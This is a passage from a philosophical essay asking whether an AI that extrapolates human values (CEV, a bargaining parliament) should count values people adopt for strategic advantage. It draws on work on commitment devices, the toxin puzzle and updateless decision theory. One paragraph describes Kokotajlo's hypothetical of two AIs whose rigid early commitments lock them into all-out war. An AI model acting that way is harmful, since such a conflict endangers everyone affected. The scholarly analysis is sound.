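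Frank extended the argument in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*. Its central proposal, as Collins (2012) summarizes it in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, is that emotions work as commitment devices. Guilt stops people from cheating even when calculation would favour it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Others can therefore trust their promises and take their threats seriously, so people with these emotions get more offers of cooperation and fewer attempts to cheat them. Loyalty works the same way, since it is safer to rely on a friend who would stay after receiving a better offer. The emotions can also be disastrous. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts that the book opens with members of the Hatfield family massacring some of the McCoys in a feud that no purely rational person would have pursued.

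If Frank is right, Ana deliberately gave herself the kind of value that evolution gave everyone. Anger at cheats and the sense of fairness that leads people to refuse insulting offers both persist because they get people better terms. An AI that removed every value with a strategic origin would have to remove these too. The result would be something like the self-interested calculator whom Frank imagined choosing a conscience, and few people would recognize that as themselves at their best.

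Frank may be wrong, however. Collins doubts that emotions are hard enough to fake, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, examined experiments in which people could make each other promises face to face before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The participants could predict their partners' choices more accurately than chance, as Frank's theory requires. But the selfish ones still earned more than those who cooperated conditionally, so evolution would have favoured selfishness. *Emotions as strategic signals* raises the more theoretical question of how much of Frank's thesis could survive if we rejected the game theory it rests on.

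These criticisms weaken Frank's account of where our emotions come from, but they are less help to someone who wants to exclude Ana's contempt because of its origin. If a value could be excluded because of its origin, whether an AI should count your loyalty to your friends would depend on how a dispute about the evolution of cooperation turns out, and that seems odd.

### How misjudging a game can pay

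The point applies beyond emotions. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel's *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) studies people whose aims differ from their real payoffs because of traits such as altruism, spite or overconfidence. Their companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), proves that in almost every game, and for almost every family of such distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player who has it. If successful types become more common, the population will therefore not come to consist of people who simply maximize their payoffs, even though those payoffs determine who succeeds.

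A distortion can benefit a player because it changes how other players respond. It also leads the player to make a slightly worse choice, but near the best choice a small mistake does almost no harm, while the other players' response may help a good deal.

One of the games that Heifetz and colleagues analyse shows this with simple numbers. Two players each choose a level of effort. If one chooses x and the other chooses y, the first receives

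(28 − 0.8y − x) · x

and the second receives the same with x and y exchanged. Each player's effort makes the other's less rewarding. If both judge the game correctly, each chooses 10 and receives 100.

Suppose the first player is overconfident and acts as if the 28 were 31.36, an error of 12%. She chooses 12, and the other player does best by cutting back to 9.2. If he had stayed at 10, her mistake would have reduced her payoff from 100 to 96. Because he cuts back, she receives 103.68, and his own payoff drops to 84.64. If her error is half as large, she chooses 11 and he chooses 9.6. Her loss from the misjudgement falls from 4 to 1, while her gain from his reduction falls only from 7.68 to 3.52.

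Others then have reason to be overconfident too. Heifetz and colleagues show that selection in this game leads the whole population to the same degree of overconfidence, an error of about 13% with these numbers. Everyone then receives about 86.7, instead of the 100 they would get if they all saw the game accurately. Ana and Ben similarly made each other worse off when they both hardened their values.

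The theorem shows that we can't assume evolution would have eliminated preferences that work as leverage, though it doesn't establish where any particular human value came from. The advantage such preferences give depends on other players responding to the distortion. An AI that reads minds would observe preferences perfectly, and the companion paper finds that even imperfect observation can be enough to keep people who simply maximize their payoffs from prevailing.

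### The number theorist's unconscious

A value's strategic origin may seem harmless when it lies in the distant past, as much of evolution's work does. Wei Dai (2009), in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, imagines a mind in which the strategy is still going on. The post is a test for anyone who proposes to extrapolate human preferences. Its simple agent has an unconscious part, which Dai calls the master, and a conscious part, the slave. The master wants health, sex, status and power. It can't control what the agent does, but it can reward the slave with pleasure, punish it with pain, and rewrite its terminal values.

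Suppose an agent's unconscious part makes its conscious part obsessed with number theory as a way of gaining status. The agent then says, honestly, that it loves mathematics for its own sake. One day it becomes convinced that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that it should go into politics and philanthropy, unaware that its values have changed because politics now offers more status. It can also honestly say that it wants power only to help others, and then lose interest in helping them once its power is secure.

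Dai asks whose preferences an AI should extract from this agent and considers three answers. One treats the agent as a single individual whose true terminal values are the unconscious part's aims. Its love of mathematics is then instrumental, like the task assigned to a subroutine in a larger program, so the AI would give the number theorist status and could ignore the mathematics.

Another answer counts only the conscious part's values, because that part runs the agent's life from day to day and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. Dai worries that the conscious part's values keep changing, so whether the AI found mathematics or philanthropy would depend on the day it looked. One commenter didn't see why this randomness was a problem, since chance plays a large part in whom we fall in love with, and we still love them after thinking about that.

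Dai's third answer is a compromise between the two parts. He attributes it to the economist Robin Hanson but isn't sure of the rationale. Hanson replied that the conscious part suffers because it can't anticipate changes in its own values. If it held values closer to those of the unconscious part, they would need less adjustment, which would reduce the disruption. But Hanson also saw a drawback, because the gap between what people say they want and what they actually want often helps them win others over. Dai then asked whether the conscious part would owe the unconscious part anything if it could take over completely, for example by building a powerful AI with values of its own choosing. Hanson found this hard to imagine without a complete redesign of the human mind, and said he had no reliable opinion about that.

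Yudkowsky rejected the idea that there is a master whose wishes could count. He wrote that if the master is natural selection, most people already agree that evolution has no moral force. He described humans as "slaves with dead masters", pushed around by influences that no longer make much sense outside the environment where they evolved. He felt no sympathy for the master and wouldn't think of it as a person. The subconscious influences mattered to him only because they are a critical part of the slave and can't be removed. Dai objected that by the master he had meant the unconscious parts of a living mind, not evolution.

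On the first answer, Ana's real value is her desire for a larger share and her contempt is only a tool, so the AI could treat her as if she still rated M at 0.6. But the same reasoning would take the mathematics away from the number theorist. Yudkowsky's answer keeps the mathematics because the conscious person cares about it, and seems to keep Ana's contempt for the same reason. Another commenter imagines that the conscious part has come to object, for its own sake, to having its values modified, and thinks a friendly AI should protect it. Ana objects in this way when she refuses the pill that would restore her tolerance.

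### Planned and unplanned advantages

The obvious difference between Ana and the rest of humanity is that she had a plan for exploiting the AI's procedure. Human anger is far older than any such procedure, and nobody planned it. Ana also responds to plans to fight her with plans of her own, which, as Yudkowsky remarks, evolution doesn't do.

This seems to matter in two ways. Discounting values like Ana's would discourage people from cultivating them, whereas discounting anger would have no effect on the evolution that produced it. There is also an earlier Ana to go back to, who rated M at 0.6, but there was never an earlier version of you without a human temper.

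But suppose a couple read about the AI's method before their daughter Clara is born, and bring her up to despise compromise so that she will get a larger share. Clara has never rated M above 0, so there is no earlier value to restore, and her contempt for compromise is as sincere as the values other people learn from their parents. Yet it exists only because her parents expected the AI to reward it. If the AI counts it, other parents will have reason to do the same, but if the AI ignores it, Clara loses out because of a scheme she had no part in.

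We can't simply exclude whatever parents instil for advantage, either. A trade union family might teach its children never to cross a picket line, because a union that holds together gets better terms. Refusing to compromise is useful here, and the parents may know exactly why. Mill similarly recommends cultivating a fixed will to do right, partly because others need to rely on it. Most people would want an AI to count the loyalty and the honesty of children brought up this way. Clara's parents differ in that they were trying to gain from the AI's own procedure.

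Even this may overstate the role of planning. Rtischev argues that competing firms have an incentive to commit themselves to maximizing something other than profit, so managers could deliberately seek the kind of advantage that the overconfident player had by accident. An AI's procedure can also give people such an advantage without their seeking it. If several communities differ in how they feel about compromise, for reasons unrelated to AI, and the AI consults people's values repeatedly, the stubborn communities will keep getting more. Their neighbours may admire their success and copy their attitudes without knowing which of them brought it about. Heifetz and colleagues allow for this sort of selection, through education and imitation as well as inheritance. After a generation or two, stubbornness could be everywhere because the procedure rewarded it, although nobody had planned this.

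Dai's model suggests a case closer to ordinary life, in which an unconscious part of Ana's mind notices what the AI would reward and slowly turns her against M, while she sincerely believes that her friends' arguments persuaded her. She planned the change if we treat her as a single agent but not if we count only her conscious mind, and in both cases M loses and Ben gets 0.2.

So there is a principled difference between Ana's contempt and ordinary human anger, but it depends on whether the AI's procedure caused the value, and only incidentally on whether anyone planned it. This difference gives the designers a reason to discount the contempt, even if the contempt is really hers. Courts sometimes do something similar when they exclude illegally obtained evidence, even if it is accurate, so that the police will have less reason to break the law next time. A victim who had nothing to do with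 the search may then see a guilty person go free, and Clara would have much the same complaint if the AI chose M.

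## The view that an ideally rational person would keep the commitment

A perfectly informed, clear-headed Ana might keep her contempt for M simply because it is useful, whether or not it is really hers. She would understand bargaining very well, and would see that people who find a compromise intolerable often don't have to accept one. Extrapolation might therefore make her more stubborn.

On this view, extrapolation could preserve Ana's vow as well as her contempt. If a rational person would stand by the vow, a delegate who represents the rational Ana would presumably stand by it too. Philosophers have long argued about whether a rational person would keep such a vow, mainly in connection with nuclear weapons.

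### Threats that a good person can't make

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who want to deter someone may do better if they have fewer options, know less or are irrational. A small country that would fight any invader, even suicidally, may never have to fight, because its larger neighbour has good reason to stay away.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies, so the nation must really intend to retaliate. But if the attack came, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, which the nation accepts as a conclusive moral reason against it.

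Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. An intention to retaliate affects what a rival does, and if it works, nobody has to act on it. Yet a rational and good person, whom Kavka calls "a captive in the prison of his own virtue", can't form this intention. Anyone who sees conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and intends to retaliate anyway, is failing either in morality or in reason.

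He can escape by making himself worse, perhaps through a programme of re-education that he hopes will give him values that allow him to retaliate. A lazy but ambitious student does something similar when he enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Ana used her friends and books to change her values in this way. Kavka adds that people sometimes make a threat credible by handing the decision to a machine or to someone known for vengefulness, and that a person's own future self can serve the same purpose. Ana's idealized self has a similar role. Ana can't attend the imaginary parliament, so she tries to shape the person her delegate will represent there.

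However, extrapolation is meant to make people better and more rational, which would undo this work. Another of Kavka's paradoxes is that if someone already has the corrupt intention and it is preventing a disaster, it may be wrong for them to reform. A wise idealized self could therefore object morally to its own improvement.

Ana can't make much use of this argument. Kavka assumes only that we should do the most useful thing when it would avert enormous harm and serious injustice, with little risk of our doing something inherently evil. The argument might apply to one of the heretics in Cederborg's parliament, if he hardened himself to refuse every deal that involved torture. Ana is only trying to get X instead of M, so her case has to rest on self-interest. It is easy to see why self-interest might lead her to acquire the stance, but harder to see why a rational person would keep it when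 doing so hurt her.

### A million dollars for an intention

In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, you will receive the money hours before you are due to drink. You may then decide not to drink and still keep the money.

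If you plan to take the money and not drink the toxin, you don't intend to drink it, and the scanner will detect that. If you plan to form the intention and then change your mind after midnight, you still have only a plan to have an intention. The contract forbids giving yourself a separate reason to drink, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, and it also forbids hypnosis.

Kavka argues that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. You can't form an intention just because you would be paid for it, any more than you can form a belief that way. A later paper, *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, argues that you can't reach the intention by deliberating because you expect to have no motive tomorrow that could explain your drinking the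 toxin on purpose.

A mind-reading AI resembles the billionaire's scanner, and Ana's vow resembles the intention to drink. Suppose that if the delegates fail to agree, the AI will choose Z, which is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben. If Ben's delegate holds out for M, refusing it will leave Ana with 0 instead of 0.6. The real Ana might mean her vow out of pride or confusion. Her idealized self sees this loss clearly and may be unable to mean the vow, even though meaning it would benefit her.

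Her contempt doesn't have this weakness, because once M disgusts her, she has a motive for refusing it that doesn't depend on any reward. She is like someone who has acquired a taste for the toxin, in whom the scanner would find an ordinary intention to drink.

### Commitments that stop paying

Some philosophers think a clear-headed person can mean the vow. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week and the second's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested together. But once the second farmer has helped, the first gains nothing by returning the favour, because he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. If at each moment he does what will be best for him from then on, his neighbour can predict that he won't return the favour, so they both harvest alone.

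Gauthier replies that we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it makes possible, including the help others give us because of it. A farmer who can sincerely promise to return the help, and then returns it, does better than one who can't. Gauthier had earlier called this kind of agent a constrained maximizer, someone who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who will keep them too, even when breaking one would benefit them more. Gauthier would also drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

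Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, agrees that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition of this sort, but denies that this makes it rational to act on it. In an example he takes from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but while under its influence he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that this too is rational, because it results from a state that is good for him to be in. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, and regards such acts as unwelcome side effects of a good decision. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, also sided against Gauthier in the dispute over nuclear deterrence.

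The disagreement is clearest when a disposition no longer benefits the person who has it. In another of Parfit's examples, two people live on a desert island, and one tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim trains himself to ignore all threats, and on one occasion this saves his life. Then, just as a rescue party lands on the beach, the bully has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut.

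Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on any disposition you had good reason to acquire. He later added that acquiring it must actually have made your life go better. Parfit points out that the victim meets this condition, because without the disposition he would have died earlier, so apparently he should keep the coconut and die now. Parfit thinks the past benefit gives him no reason to do this. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition still be beneficial, but then it would be rational to break a promise secretly once you had got what you wanted in return, which his defence of morality was supposed to rule out.

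Ana could face the same choice. Suppose the parliament settles three separate questions, each with the same options and values as before, and she has vowed to refuse M every time. Ben's delegate gives way on the first two, so she gets 1 each time. On the third he holds firm, and refusing M will leave her with 0. If she refuses, she ends up with 2.0 in total, more than the 1.8 she would have had without the vow. It is rational for her to refuse on Gauthier's view, but on Parfit's she should take M and finish with 2.6. But if Ben's delegate could foresee that she would give in, he would hold firm from the start, and she would get only 1.8. For Gauthier this counts against Parfit's idea of rationality, while Parfit would say it only shows that irrationality can be advantageous.

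The dispute matters because extrapolation is supposed to correct bad reasoning. If Parfit is right that keeping the vow at a loss is bad reasoning, a procedure that helped Ana think better would remove her willingness to do so. But if Gauthier is right, that willingness involves no mistake for the procedure to correct.

Yet even Gauthier's theory gives Ana only limited support. In his 1994 paper, Gauthier imagines two farmers who share a lane, one of whom threatens to let it fall into ruin if the other stops helping to maintain it. If the threat fails, carrying it out will leave the threatener worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier therefore concludes that carrying out a failed threat is normally irrational, and that a rational person usually can't make such a threat sincerely. He acknowledges that this undercuts his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

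He allows an exception for threats that belong to a policy that is beneficial overall, as in the case of the three questions. The exception doesn't cover a threat whose failure would outweigh everything the policy could gain. An AI following CEV might settle the whole future in a single bargain, and Ana would then have no other victories to make up for her loss.

His theory is more useful to Ana if she wants to cooperate. She could assure Ben that she will leave her values alone if he does the same. They would both prefer M to the coin toss they would get if they both hardened, and two constrained maximizers could trust each other to keep their word. But eight billion people can't exchange assurances before an AI reads their minds, and it is less clear why anyone should keep a promise they would have made but didn't.

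### Changing the preference instead

Ana could also avoid the dispute by changing what she wants, since she would then never have to act against her preferences. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, recommends this to nations as well. In his view, a nation that hates harm but can prevent an attack only by being ready to retaliate should come to prefer retaliation for its own sake.

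In one of his illustrations, a nation would cause 50 units of harm by retaliating, so refraining is worth 50. Coming to prefer retaliation has a 99% chance of preventing 100 units of harm and a 1% chance of leading to 100 units of harm, so it is worth about 98. The nation therefore has reason to become willing to inflict harm because it hates harm.

One objection is that the new preference no longer serves its purpose once the enemy attacks. MacIntosh replies that this would matter only if the nation wanted retaliation as a means to something else. The nation acquired the preference for an instrumental reason, but it now prefers retaliation for its own sake, and whether an act is rational depends on the agent's preferences at the time. This also describes Ana's adopted value well. MacIntosh's argument requires counting the benefits of having a preference as a reason to have it, which many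 philosophers would call a reason of the wrong kind.

Kavka considered such changes in preferences a form of corruption. MacIntosh asks by what standard they are corrupt, since the old preferences recommended the change. He accepts that a person whose strongest wish is to stay true to her present character has no reason to make it. That could matter under CEV, which takes account of the people we wish we were, because many of us would like to be people who don't change their preferences in this way.

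MacIntosh also thinks that the change should be as small as possible. The nation should keep hating harm except when it retaliates against an attacker who would have responded to deterrence. If nothing could have stopped the attack, it should not retaliate. By this standard, Ana changed more than she needed to, because a fall from 0.6 to 0.49 would have been enough. She should also have learned to dislike M only when her dislike could affect the AI's choice.

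MacIntosh also holds that an ideally rational person would need no friends or books to change her preferences. Her preferences would change as soon as she saw the advantage of changing them, much as her beliefs change when she sees good evidence. Most real people may be unable to do this, but he regards that as a limitation. Extrapolation is supposed to remove limitations, so it might, worryingly, give people this ability.

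On this view, idealization would give Ben a strategic value, even though he has never read about the AI's method or tried to acquire such a value. His idealized self would learn of Ana's contempt for M, see that finding X worthless would turn a certain loss into a coin toss, and immediately find X worthless. It is hard to accept this as an account of what Ben really wants. That seems a good reason not to build this kind of rationality into the ideal, even if MacIntosh is right about what rationality requires.

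### When the bargaining happens

Extrapolation could have this effect on Ben because he had yet to bargain. Ana is in the same position if the idealized selves bargain only after extrapolation, as in the parliament. When the AI works out whether a better-informed Ana would keep her stance, the stance hasn't yet gained her anything, and part of what she learns is how much it could gain her.

She has reason to keep the commitment by both her old values and her new ones, as long as Ben's idealized self doesn't respond in kind. If he does, she gets the coin toss, which is better than M only by her new values.

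Suppose instead that the AI had already settled what everyone would get, or that the idealized Ana believed her answer would change nothing. She would have no further use for a vow, although any contempt she held for its own sake might remain. Designers could try to make the idealized selves believe their answers change nothing by hiding the coming bargain from them. But CEV is meant to reflect what people would want if they knew more, and how the AI will use their answers seems important to know.

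Armstrong's method involves no negotiation, but there too the reward comes after extrapolation, so a value that comes through unchanged still earns it.

Removing Ana's contempt might not stop her either. Suppose extrapolation restores her 0.6 but she still understands bargaining very well. She now thinks M is quite good but knows that X is better, so she instructs her delegate to refuse M. She no longer has the adopted value, but her new policy commitment could have the same effect. Armstrong's sum would ignore the commitment, but a parliament might not.

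The toxin puzzle suggests that Ana couldn't simply decide to mean her vow. However, the billionaire's contract in that puzzle ruled out hitmen and other outside help. If the parliament lets people give their delegates irrevocable instructions, Ana doesn't have to be able to keep the vow herself. Designers who wanted to stop her would have to deny her such devices as well as restore her values.

### A reason that depends on the procedure

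Whether Ana should take up the contempt in the first place depends on what she expects the AI to do with it. Let *q* be the chance that the procedure removes her new value, and let *c* be the cost to her of living with it, measured by her original values. The cost might include some tedious friends and a good many tolerable compromises that she can no longer enjoy. If the value survives extrapolation, she gains 0.4, so adopting it pays only if

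(1 − *q*) × 0.4 > *c*

Suppose *c* is 0.1. If the procedure has a 0.5 chance of removing the value, her expected gain is 0.2, which is more than *c*, so adopting the value is worthwhile. If the chance of removal is 0.8, her expected gain is only 0.08, so adopting it isn't worthwhile. The chance of removal must be below 0.75 for her to benefit overall.

Ana would presumably lose less from the smaller shift to 0.49, perhaps only 0.02, and it would still win her X. She would then gain on balance from adopting it whenever the chance of removal was below 0.95. To discourage her, a procedure would have to catch slight shifts in taste more reliably than outright disgust, although slight shifts are presumably harder to notice.

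The claim that an ideally rational person would keep the commitment leads to circular reasoning. A procedure might keep a strategic stance if a rational, well-informed person would have reason to hold it. But whether Ana has such a reason depends on *q*, which itself depends on whether she has one.

If she is certain that the procedure will count her stance, *q* is 0, and she gains 0.4 from the stance while losing only 0.1 by holding it. She therefore has reason to hold it, so the procedure counts it, as she expected. If she is certain that the procedure will remove it, *q* is 1, and she loses 0.1 by holding it and gains nothing. She then has no reason to hold it, so the procedure removes it, again as she expected.

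Learning more about M, Ben or bargaining theory won't settle which of these predictions she should make, because she still won't know what the procedure will do. So anyone who argues that the idealized Ana would keep her stance because it is useful has already assumed a procedure that rewards it.

The circle applies less to contempt Ana already has, since the reward is no longer her reason for despising M. The things that depend on *q* are her decision to begin despising him, her reason for standing by a vow, and any wish to keep the contempt only because it is useful.

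### Choosing a policy in advance

Updateless decision theory, a family of proposals, may seem to offer a way out. On these proposals, an agent works out in advance which policy looks best, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation that might arise. It then follows that policy, even in situations where doing so hurts, rather than deciding afresh each time it learns something. An updateless agent would drink the toxin, because a policy of drinking wins the million dollars if the scanner can detect that policy.

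The theory resembles a view of threats that Gauthier once held and later gave up. On that view, you should carry out a failed threat if it was reasonable to make it. He came to think this meant ignoring something important you had since learned, that the threat had failed. An updateless agent ignores this deliberately, because an agent who would back down on learning it could not have made the threat credible.

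So an updateless Ana would ask which policy would have looked best before she began, given that the AI would predict it, rather than whether her stance is still useful. If she expected the AI to count a firmly kept stance, her best policy would be to keep it firmly. But she would still need an estimate of *q*, so the same inequality would apply at an earlier point. Other people can choose policies in advance too. If Ben's policy were never to give way to a stance adopted for gain, Ana's stance would win her nothing in a negotiation with him. Each of them would like to settle on a policy first and leave the other to adapt to it.

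In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. Being first means committing before you learn what the other side has committed to, so that they have to adapt to you. It isn't strictly a matter of clock time. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents who expect to bargain have an incentive to do it as early as possible.

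People may make these commitments before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. They have adopted different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. Kokotajlo also recalls resolving to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and is now glad that no real commitment was possible. Holding idealized selves to early commitments fits badly with extrapolation, which is meant to let people think for longer before anything depends on their views. It could give control of the future to whoever stopped thinking first.

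Even without a race, updateless agents must judge their policies using some set of starting beliefs. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that agents with different starting beliefs may choose conflicting policies, and that no rule independent of those beliefs could determine when they should change their plans in response to what they learn about each other.

The starting point could settle the matter for Ana. If she judges from the day she first read about the AI's method, she knows that she is Ana and that X is her favourite, so a policy of holding out looks attractive. If she judges from an imaginary earlier point at which she is equally likely to turn out to be Ana or Ben, X is worth 0.6 to her on average, Y is worth 0.5 and M is worth 0.65, so she would choose a policy of leaving her values alone. Asking what she would want if she knew more doesn't tell us which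 starting point to use, because both require her to set aside things she already knows.

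## The view that the answer depends on the procedure

If wanting to know more doesn't determine where Ana should start her reasoning, the designers will have to choose a starting point for her, and they may have to choose much else. On this view, there is no fact about what the idealized Ana thinks of M until someone decides how to idealize her, and two reasonable decisions could lead to opposite answers.

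Bluffs and vows cause little trouble here. The difficulty is with contempt she really feels, especially if she wants the AI to count it.

### A person without a goal slot

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the theory that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if, and because, the person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. On this theory, the outcome of the procedure makes things good, whereas on Parfit's view well-informed people want good things because those things are already good.

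Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with a slot where its programmers have written its goal of maximizing paperclips. We could learn Clippy's goal by reading the slot, and if we made Clippy much cleverer, we could check that the goal stayed the same. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and feelings from which the procedure must produce coherent values. So designers can't improve Ana's knowledge while holding her values fixed, because on this theory her values are whatever the procedure produces. Even in Armstrong's model, the AI constructs its tidy numbers from predicted choices.

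One of Carlsmith's examples is close to Ana's case. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to you. It contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Should your idealized self read it? Afterwards you would say it had shown you a better way to live, but today you might call it brainwashing. Ana thinks her books taught her to see M clearly, and she might regard an equally truthful book in praise of M as propaganda, though the old Ana would have said the opposite.

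Giving Ana "full information" presumably means giving her both books, and Carlsmith doubts that this would settle much. If facts can't settle what a person should want for its own sake, having all the facts won't settle it either. Designers could also require empathy or calm, but each requirement involves its own value judgment. If Ana despises M most when she is angry, for example, designers who require calm have to decide that her calm moods are the better guide.

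### Ice cream and petrol

In 2005, Enoch asked why a subjectivist should idealize at all. That question is harder to answer if the procedure creates the result. As Enoch points out, we put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right. He also rejects the defence that idealized desires match our judgments about what is good for people, because he thinks a theory needs a further rationale.

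Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies to Enoch that a desire based on a misconception isn't for the thing as it is. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream you like best. You cleanse your palate between flavours, and vary the order in case toothpaste has spoiled the first one. Nobody running the test needs to know which flavour ought to win. The precautions give you an accurate impression of each flavour, and the result then depends on which one you like best. Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, stood by his objection.

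Sobel's reply gives the AI a good reason to correct Ana's false ideas about M and to show her what life under M would be like. But what it would be like for Ana depends partly on whether she still despises M. She would find daily life under M galling if she did, and fairly pleasant if she had become tolerant of it. Both forecasts could be perfectly accurate, so we can't use accuracy to decide whether to consult the contemptuous Ana or the tolerant one.

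Perhaps we could do without the idealized self. Reitsma (2026) argues for a simpler subjectivism, based on the basic desires people actually have, in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*. The standard test case is a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink a glass of petrol by mistake. On Reitsma's account, the man has no good reason to drink the petrol because it won't satisfy the desire he already has. Ana's contempt would then seem to count as it stands, since she no longer holds it for the sake of anything else.

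Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, replies that this account contains a hidden idealization, because what is advisable for the drinker is what a better-informed version of him would advise. Jurjako defends idealizing because it allows for people being mistaken about their reasons. He also thinks that we may revise even our basic desires as we reflect, and that there need be no fact beforehand about whether those desires will keep their authority. He welcomes this consequence, which is close to the view that nothing about Ana settles the matter in advance.

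Jurjako also points out that once the AI has worked out what the idealized Ana is like, it must still choose whether to follow her example or her advice. In an example he takes from the philosopher Michael Smith, a man has lost so badly at squash that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. If the real man walked over, he might lose control, so the rational version would advise him to leave the court.

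Suppose that the idealized Ana has lost her contempt and rates M at 0.6. If the AI adopts her preferences, M wins. If it asks her what would be best for the actual Ana, who would be miserable under M, she might well recommend X. So two designers could agree completely about the idealized Ana and still disagree about what the AI should do.

### Asking Ana first or teaching her first

CEV counts only the desires that a person would want it to count, and Yudkowsky wrote that this check comes "earlier in order of evaluation". The AI checks whether the person wants a desire included before it works out what sort of AI their extrapolated volition would choose. This order can determine whether an entrenched value is counted.

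Suppose Ana wants the AI to count her contempt partly because her friends have told her that compromises like M ruined every town that tried them. The stories are false. If she learned this, she would still feel disgusted by M out of habit, but she would be ashamed of the feeling and want the AI to leave it out.

If the AI asks first, Ana says she wants her contempt counted, and the AI records it as a rating of 0. The AI then tells her the truth about the towns. She would now answer differently, but the AI does not ask again, and X wins.

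If the AI first teaches her about the towns, she then asks it to ignore her disgust. If whatever she used to like about M still appeals to her underneath, her rating goes back to 0.6, and M wins. The AI has used the same facts and taken the same two steps, but in a different order.

The order makes no difference if Ana is already ashamed of her contempt, because she would ask the AI to ignore it either way. It also makes no difference if she would want the contempt counted whatever she learned. The order matters when her endorsement depends on something she would give up if she learned more. Many ordinary convictions probably depend on such things too, so a rule about the order would affect people who have never heard of the bargaining.

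Yudkowsky's text partly supports both orders. He puts the check early, but he also says people may want things they "wouldn't want to want if we knew more". In the case of Fred and Steve, the AI considers how Fred's wish to be free of hatred would develop over years of learning, which is closer to teaching first. London and Mohseni also recommend treating our present values as hypotheses and consulting a range of values before committing to trade-offs. Their advice assumes that reflection takes almost no time or effort, and it is meant for someone making her own decisions. It doesn't cover when an AI should treat Ana's wishes about herself as final.

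Varying the order, as Sobel's ice cream tasters do, wouldn't obviously show which version of Ana to trust, even though an AI could model her both ways from the same starting point, which no taster can do. When two tastings disagree, we suspect that something like toothpaste gave a false impression of a flavour. But both versions of Ana end up knowing the truth about M, so neither result is obviously the distorted one. Sobel himself had used a harder example against theories that require full information. Someone who has experienced many kisses can't then find out what another would have been like as a first kiss, because some of what we can learn depends on what we haven't yet learned.

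### Procedures that approve of themselves

Yudkowsky didn't expect the programmers to get the procedure right on the first attempt. He wanted a starting procedure good enough to work out what procedure people would prefer, which could then replace it. But he acknowledged that different starting definitions might lead either to the same endpoint or to different "self-consistent attractors", meaning stable endpoints that each look best by their own standard. If there were several, he was prepared to accept any that gave people a good world to live in.

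Either order, asking Ana first or teaching her first, could produce an Ana who prefers it. If the AI asks first and preserves her contempt, the resulting Ana will probably prefer that order, since it spared her an outcome she despises. If the AI teaches her first, the resulting Ana would be glad to be rid of the contempt and would prefer teaching first.

Carlsmith concludes that self-approval doesn't show that a procedure is good, because it is too easy to produce. Someone who could brainwash you into wanting only paperclips could probably also make you grateful for it. If we say that the right procedure is the one an idealized Ana would choose, we have to know how to idealize her before we can find out what she would choose. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select.

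We could break the circle by asking the actual Ana how she wants the AI to extrapolate her values. But then her present opinion about procedures couldn't be corrected, while all her other beliefs could. Her opinions about procedures may also conflict, since she might want the AI both to count her contempt and to ignore anything she acquired by scheming. Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why her wishes about her desires should overrule the desires themselves. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar objection, that preferences about how to settle conflicts between values are themselves values, and that people differ about these too. It adds that evidence about people's behaviour can't show which way of constructing values is correct, so watching Ana more closely wouldn't settle the order.

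Designers could choose to teach first simply because it would discourage people from doing what Ana did. That is a sensible practical reason, but Yudkowsky was wary of choosing a procedure for its results. He would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and he considered it a sign of failure if they looked through sixteen attempts for one they liked.

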